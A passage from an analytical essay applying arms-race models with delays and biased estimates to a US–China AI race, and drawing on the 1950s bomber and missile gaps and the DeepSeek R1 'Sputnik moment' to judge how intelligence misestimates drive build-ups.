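In the worked example, the critical delay is about 3.9 years. If the delay is longer, each side keeps building or cutting in response to conditions that have since changed, and the two overtake each other in turn, in a cycle of about 16 years. An earlier analysis by Hill put the threshold three times too high, which would be nearly 12 years here. Strong fatigue steadies Richardson's original race but makes the delayed one easier to destabilize. If the fatigue coefficient a doubles to 0.6, the critical delay falls to 2.2 years, because each side overcorrects more sharply.

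Faria and Martynyuk also let hostility vary with the level of arms instead of staying constant like g. Beyond the threshold, if hostility grows more slowly once arsenals are large, the race can settle into a repeating cycle of build-up and relaxation. If it grows faster, there is no stable cycle, and a small shock can set off an escalation. They conclude that slow decisions can make peace impossible even when both sides want it.

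That conclusion depends on how late a side feels its own costs. AI companies feel some costs late, since Anthropic has signed contracts that run for up to two decades. But a critical delay of 3.9 years is long compared with the months companies usually keep a model internal, and chip bills also arrive in less than 3.9 years.

### Biased estimates

A delay does no harm at the resting point because nothing is changing there, so old information is still correct. A bias does not correct itself in this way. Let each side see 1 + m times what its rival really has, where m is the bias and has nothing to do with the decisiveness of a technology race. A's equation becomes:

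dx/dt = k(1 + m)y − ax + g

If both sides have the same bias, they settle at g/(a − k(1 + m)):

| Bias m | What each side sees | Resting level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | half the truth | 8 |
| 0 | the truth | 10 |
| 1 | twice the truth | 20 |
| 1.5 | two and a half times the truth | 40 |
| 2 | three times the truth | none |

Two countries would level off at 10 units if they saw each other's capability accurately, but they never stop building if each sees three times what the other has. An analyst who confused Huawei's chips with Nvidia's, as in the Inner Mongolian example, would already have a bias of about 1.

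One accurate side helps a great deal. With separate biases, the race settles if:

ab > kl(1 + m for A)(1 + m for B)

In the worked example, the race settles only if the multiples by which A and B misjudge each other's capability have a product below 9. If A sees three times B's actual capability and B sees A's accurately, the product is 3, and the race settles with A at 20 units and B at 13.3. B builds more than it would have if A had judged correctly.

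The form of the error also matters. Suppose each side always believes that the other has a secret stock of 10 units. This adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to g, and both settle at 15. A larger imagined stock would raise that level, but no fixed amount could stop the two sides from settling. Verification could therefore help even if it left some chips unaccounted for. If inspectors could show that a rival had at most a certain number of hidden chips, the fear of hidden chips would no longer grow with everything the rival built.

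A government can also make two opposite errors that cancel out. If it thinks its rival has twice as much AI as it really does, but treats only half of that as a military threat, it behaves exactly as in the original example. Better intelligence about the rival could upset this balance, as could a growing belief that all AI is military.

Governments could err in either direction when estimating a rival's AI capability. A government that counts only public models will underestimate its rival, and rapid progress makes that worse. If B's capability doubles every six months, a six-month-old estimate is half of B's current level. A government that knows it is missing something may plan for the worst and overestimate. Accurate information reduces the build-up only when it corrects an overestimate. If each side had seen only half of the other's capability, accurate information would raise the resting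 level from 8 to 10.

### Secret progress and agreements to slow down

Late information does more damage when the players make choices. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of two firms by assuming that each firm keeps an AI model secret for a fixed time, the lag, before releasing it. Each firm knows its own progress but sees its rival's only after the lag. Profits and the risk of disaster depend only on released models.

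In the basic model, firms pace themselves because each knows that the other will start racing if it breaks the agreement. If a firm's racing is detected only after a lag, it can build a lead that its rival can't win back once both are racing. A longer lag produces a larger lead. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing, however short the lag. They can sustain it with a lag of any length when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough.

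With the values used for these firms earlier, their formula gives these limits:

| Risk of disaster a year when above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| below 5% | none |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | any lag |

At most of these risk levels, a few months of secrecy would do no harm. But according to Mills, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether. If the companies did stop, the lag would have no limit, and an agreement that would have survived a 9% risk with prompt releases would fail.

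Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through evaluators like METR who work inside the company. For this to work, the evaluators would have to tell a rival enough to act on, but Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's report to keep it from competitors.

The assumption that internal models are harmless is doubtful. Mills attributes the attack on Hugging Face to unreleased models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If internal models are dangerous, a firm that raced in secret would face the danger before it earned anything from its new model, which might deter some of the cheating that the arms race model predicts.

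### When openness raises the risk

Knowing more about a rival doesn't always make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare contests between two states that know both sides' capabilities, only their own, or neither. States that know neither take no more risk than those that know only their own, because each is unsure whether cutting safety would gain it anything.

Making both capabilities public has two opposite effects. If states discover a wide gap, they compete less, since the one behind has little chance and the one ahead has room to be careful. States that discover they are close cut back on safety to get ahead. The first effect is stronger in most races, but the second can outweigh it when the states are bitter enemies and the race is very decisive (a tiny lead almost guarantees victory). In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, making capabilities public becomes the more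 dangerous option at a decisiveness of 6.

In the extreme case, the better performer always wins. If the states know that their capabilities differ by Δ, the leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1, where η is enmity. When η is 0.8, the leader is fully safe with a gap of 0.8 or more. A gap of 0.4 leads to disaster half the time, and a gap of 0.1 leads to disaster nearly nine times in ten.

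Their historical examples fit this pattern, though they chose the examples to illustrate the theory. The United States did not hurry its satellite programme until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, but its neighbours might not have been able to race even if they had known.

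For the United States and China, the effect of openness may depend on what each side reveals. Published test scores show that their models are months apart, and revealing such a small gap is dangerous in a decisive race. Counts of compute, however, show a large American lead. Outsiders don't know how far apart the strongest internal models are, so disclosing them could reveal either a small gap or a large one.

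On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI partly revealed one such capability. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

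An ally could therefore check the claim, while China had to guess how serious the weaknesses were. China also couldn't assume that only American companies had found them, since two had found them independently. A government in that position has good reason to fear the worst, which means a larger m in Richardson's equations.

But a country can defend itself against this threat without a good estimate of y. According to the two companies, the weaknesses don't affect the newer American encryption standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027, and the National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to hurry. A country that makes the same switch protects its future messages from these particular weaknesses, however good its rival's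 models are at exploiting them, and it doesn't have to build more AI of its own.

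## The bomber gap and the missile gap as precedents

In the 1950s American officials had to estimate a Soviet arsenal they could rarely see. They feared the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, first in long-range bombers and then in missiles, and both times they were wrong. The American government has since declassified many of its forecasts, so historians can compare them with what the Soviet Union built. Some writers on AI now cite the missile gap as a warning against alarm over China.

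### The bomber gap

At an air display in Moscow in 1955, Soviet pilots flew ten Bison bombers around the reviewing stand several times in different formations. The Bison was a four-engine jet that seemed comparable to the American B-52. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of Cold War intelligence, the display gave the impression of at least 20 aircraft. Since part of any bomber force is always out of service, analysts could assume that as many as 40 existed, though the Soviet Union probably had only the ten it flew that day.

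In 1954 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they forecast 400 Bison jet bombers and 300 propeller-driven Bear heavy bombers by that date. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service with its long-range air force, so the 1956 forecast was more than three times the actual number.

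The analysts wrote that they lacked the intelligence to forecast the bomber force with confidence, so they relied on what Soviet factories could produce and what Soviet leaders would probably want. They also mentioned that the Soviet Union might decide to concentrate on missiles instead, as it later did.

On 4 July 1956, an American U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, flew over the Soviet Union for the first time, partly to look for Bison bombers. The US Air Force claimed that the Soviets already had almost 100, but the flights that month found none at the nine bomber bases they photographed. Because of these photographs, the White House turned down Air Force requests for more B-52s.

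When the CIA lowered its Bison bomber figures in November, some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the change to save money. The White House could not explain the change to Congress because the U-2 was secret. Official estimates of Soviet bomber production stayed too high until the end of 1957.

### The missile gap

By then attention had moved to missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In response, the United States began or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of histories and declassified documents.

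In November a committee appointed by President Eisenhower and led by H. Rowan Gaither warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It called for spending much more on missiles and civilian shelters. Its report was secret, but its conclusions soon reached the newspapers.

In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. Senators suspected a trick, and Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, summoned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, to explain the change.

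The new yardstick still gave very high numbers. The agencies approved the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), also known as NIE 11-8-59, on 9 February. The table compares its forecasts of ICBMs ready on their launchers with the later count of actual launchers that Bird and Bird reproduce:

| Date | Actual launchers | Agreed forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
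| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agreed forecast was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 but only four to five times too high for mid-1963, because by then the Soviet Union had begun to build in earnest.

The agencies disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted. Most of them thought it was seeking enough missiles to deter an American attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent. Air Force intelligence thought it wanted enough superiority to dictate terms to the United States. By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single forecast, and their next estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes.

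Air Force generals took their case to the public, with support from influential senators. One of them, John F. Kennedy, attacked the Eisenhower administration over the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign.

The evidence that ended the dispute began to arrive in August 1960, the same month as the 36 footnotes. The first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union that month than all 24 U-2 flights together. In December another satellite photographed an ICBM site. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax.

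The agencies issued a new estimate, NIE 11-8/1-61, on 21 September 1961. The text, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, announces a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. The forecasts for mid-1963, when the true figure was 91, had changed as follows:

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
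|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | no separate figure |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 | no separate figure |

The analysts' September forecast for 1963 was right, but their estimate of the Soviet force at the time was still at least twice the four launchers that existed, partly because they allowed for sites that the satellites might have missed.

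### How the estimates went wrong

Gates was right to distinguish what the Soviet Union could build from what it intended to build, but the analysts had almost no direct evidence of its intentions. They had to infer them, partly from production capacity. The low end of their range for 1961 matched the output of one missile factory, and the high end matched the output of two.

They also calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need to destroy American bases, assuming the planners could estimate the number of future bases from public sources. This amounts to a reaction rule in which the number of Soviet missiles depends on the number of American targets. The rule failed because Soviet leaders did not follow it. According to the September 1961 estimate, they decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a better one.

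The first Soviet ICBM flew well but was impractical as a weapon because it weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed huge support facilities, and ran on a fuel that crews could not store in the missile for long. Soviet engineers kept testing it, and American analysts took the tests as a sign that deployment would follow.

Soviet industry was producing missiles in large numbers, but most could not reach the United States. The September 1961 estimate put the medium-range missile force at 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of Western Europe. In the same document, the analysts cut their estimate of another kind of missile and admitted that Soviet planners seemed to want more medium-range missiles than previously supposed.

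Agencies also had budgets at stake. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American bombers and missiles built in response, made the highest forecasts, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. Bird and Bird consider this pattern unsurprising. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but low forecasts also served their budget interests, so their accuracy is weak evidence that they analyzed the intelligence better. Self-interest can't explain the whole error, because the CIA had no missiles to buy and its August 1960 forecast for 1963 was still more than four times too high.

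Khrushchev made matters worse by bluffing. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". A CIA paper that June presented the claim as fact. If he hoped to deter the United States cheaply, the bluff worked for a time, but it also helped American officials who wanted more missiles.

None of these errors would have lasted if the analysts had been able to see the Soviet bombers and missiles. Eisenhower suspended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy because he feared diplomatic repercussions. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights ended permanently.

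That left analysts arguing about what the lack of evidence meant. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who ought to have left traces. The Air Force replied that the missiles were in places nobody had photographed. Inlow's argument was better, but only wide satellite coverage could show that the missiles were not there.

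### What the United States built

A false estimate of a rival's arsenal can start an arms build-up. In June 1961 the majority estimate of current Soviet strength was 50 to 100 launchers, at least 12 times the actual number. In the worked example, the race no longer settles at a stable level if one side estimates its rival's arsenal at nine times its actual size, even if the rival's own estimate is accurate.

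A mistake that lasts only a few years still leaves effects behind. Suppose that both sides are resting at 10 units when A begins to see ten times what B really has:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| When the error begins | 10 | 10 |
| Four years later, when A learns the truth | 35.3 | 13.8 |
| Two years after that | 24.6 | 14.9 |
| Four years after A learns the truth | 18.7 | 14.4 |

B keeps building for about two years after A has discovered its mistake, because B is reacting to weapons that A really has.

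In the example, A starts to cut as soon as it sees clearly, but the United States kept building. It was ahead of the Soviet Union in ICBMs by 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959, but it went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Better estimates still helped to restrain it. Bird and Bird credit the September 1961 estimate with giving the government a basis for putting its weapons programmes in order in 1962 and 1963. Some officers had wanted far more missiles, and Gresham mentions a figure of 10,000 Minutemen.

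Several things could explain why the build-up continued after the missile gap was disproved. The Soviet force was growing by then, from 4 launchers to 91 in two years, and American officials may have wanted to stay ahead. The alarm had also led to factories, contracts and military units whose supporters could argue for more without a missile gap. In Richardson's terms, part of what began as reaction had become grievance, which does not fall when estimates of the rival's forces are revised down.

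The Soviet Union then built missiles on a much larger scale. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* describes Soviet leaders as willing to make heavy sacrifices to match or exceed American missile deployments. This looks like the Soviet response in an arms spiral that an American mistake had started.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, rejects that reading of the Cold War, arguing that the United States was never the lead cause of an action–reaction arms race and that Soviet leaders sometimes built when the United States held back and held back when it built. Soviet deployments from 1958 to 1961 support part of this argument, since the Soviet Union deployed only four ICBM launchers while the United States was funding a dozen programmes. But the Soviet Union was also developing a better missile during those years, so an observer who counted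 only launchers would have mistaken a delay for a lack of response.

### Forecasts that were too low

The missile gap encouraged a belief that American intelligence always exaggerated Soviet strength. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter challenged that belief in two articles in *Foreign Policy*. He compared past American forecasts with the forces the Soviet Union had since deployed, and found that forecasts of Soviet missiles made in the 1960s had often been too low. He reasoned that if fear of an exaggerated threat had driven American policy, the forecasts would have been too high and American forces would have kept growing, so he concluded that the two countries were rivals but not in a race.

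The dispute over Wohlstetter's work continued for decades. In the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Gregory Jones, who supplied many of Wohlstetter's figures, defends the articles as an attempt to base policy on facts and points out that they showed a fall in the total number of American strategic nuclear weapons. Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather had been Wohlstetter's main opponent, replies that Wohlstetter chose the measure that suited him. In the same years, American officials regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet progress in putting several warheads on one missile. The United States was also well ahead in total missile warheads.

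Both can be right, because the same analysts could underestimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would build and overestimate how good they would be. The CIA's own history also supports Wohlstetter's finding about numbers. It concludes that forecasts in the 1960s were too low by about as many launchers as earlier ones had been too high.

The CIA's August 1960 forecast of Soviet launchers for 1963 was 4.4 times the true figure, an excess of 309 launchers. A later forecast that was 309 too low when the Soviet Union had 1,000 launchers would still have been 69% of the true figure. In Richardson's equations, a side reacts in proportion to its rival's level, so the first error would multiply the reaction by 4.4 and the second would reduce it by less than a third.

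Satellites could photograph only what the Soviet Union had already begun to build, so they did not prevent the later errors. A missile site took more than 18 months to complete, which made forecasts for the next year or two fairly good, but longer-range forecasts still depended on guessing what Soviet leaders would decide. After learning that the Soviet Union had built far less than it could have, analysts underestimated how much it was willing to spend.

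### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American commentators drew on the same Cold War history. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" and a wake-up call for a country that might lose its lead. Liu and Widder recount that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated R1 as an arrival out of nowhere that had put China ahead. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer of its chips.

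Sputnik and R1 were both real achievements. But it was a mistake in 1957 to infer a large missile force from a few successful launches, and it would have been a similar mistake in 2025 to infer a Chinese lead in AI from one good model. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's o1, which had shown that the same approach worked. Later measurements, including Epoch AI's, have put Chinese models several months behind American ones on average. The United States also has several times China's compute, and a country needs compute to deploy a model widely, much as the Soviet Union needed launch sites as well as a working rocket.

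The fear that China was close behind had a firmer basis than the fear of a missile gap, because anyone could download R1 and test it, while the Soviet ICBM force of 1961 was mostly imaginary. R1 competed with American models despite using a small fraction of the compute that people assumed they had needed. A lead of months is small enough to worry the leading country's government.

The policy response did resemble the one in 1957. Liu and Widder found that neither government gave up its belief in scale, and that American officials cited efficient Chinese models as a reason to expand energy supplies and build faster. A model that needed less compute might instead have persuaded governments to build less. Alarm over the missile gap reinforced itself, as Liu and Widder say talk of an AI race does. But that alarm ended when the evidence improved, whereas people have asked who is winning after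 every major Chinese model since R1.

### Whether the AI gap is another missile gap

*Do We Have an AI Gap*, a commentary on a technology news site, treats warnings of an "AI gap" with China as a repeat of the Cold War story, with models in place of missiles and more spending as the remedy. It points out that by the time the missile gap proved false, the money had been spent and the policies had become entrenched. The history supports that point, but whether the warnings about AI are false depends on evidence about Chinese AI.

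The missile-gap analysts inferred Soviet plans from Soviet factories, and The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* argues that American officials make a similar error when they mistake China's crowded commercial market for a centrally planned threat. Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue by installing AI systems for businesses, and MiniMax earns about 70% from customers abroad who pay to use its models. Alibaba released its Qwen models openly to attract customers to its cloud service. These commercial motives are good reasons not to read every Chinese release as a move by the state, but they leave open how the Chinese military might use the results, as American experience with Claude shows.

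The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* offers the strongest reason to doubt the comparison with the missile gap, though it does not discuss the missile gap itself. It quotes Aaron Estes, a former intelligence official now at a cybersecurity company, who thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and is more willing to use them. A three-month lead could then disappear quickly. If he is right, officials could measure the gap between models perfectly and still misjudge the danger, because it would depend on how militaries use the models.

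The missile gap was also a dispute about hardware. By 1957 both countries knew how to build an ICBM or soon would, and the question was how many each would deploy. With AI, few people doubt that the United States has more chips, and the dispute is mostly about how capable the models are. That capability can spread faster than a country can build launch sites. American satellites gave more than a year's warning of a Soviet missile complex, whereas a Chinese company can copy a method or release a better model within months. A claim about an AI gap can therefore become true or false between the time an official makes it and the time Congress votes on it.

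In the 1950s the main beneficiaries of alarm were the armed services, opposition politicians and arms manufacturers. AI companies also benefit when they use fear of China to argue for lighter rules or tighter chip controls. They produce much of the evidence about AI capability, so they have more influence over estimates of it than most arms makers had over estimates of Soviet weapons. Industry did have some influence in 1959, when the panel that advised Dulles on Soviet missiles had a chairman from Hughes Aircraft and other members from Sylvania and Space Technology Laboratory. Yet the panel concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace, which undercut talk of a crash effort. A company's interest is a reason to check its claims, but it does not make them false. Alarm can also cost companies money, and Nvidia's shareholders have lost money because of it.

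Disputes over missile numbers are easier to settle than disputes over AI capability because missiles can be counted in photographs. Thirteen months after the first satellite film came back, most of the American government agreed on roughly how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. A satellite can find a large Chinese data centre, but it cannot show how capable an unreleased model is. Even good evidence may fail to persuade people who cannot inspect it. The CIA had this problem when it lowered its estimates of Soviet Bison bombers without mentioning the U-2. Readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic also cannot inspect all the evidence.
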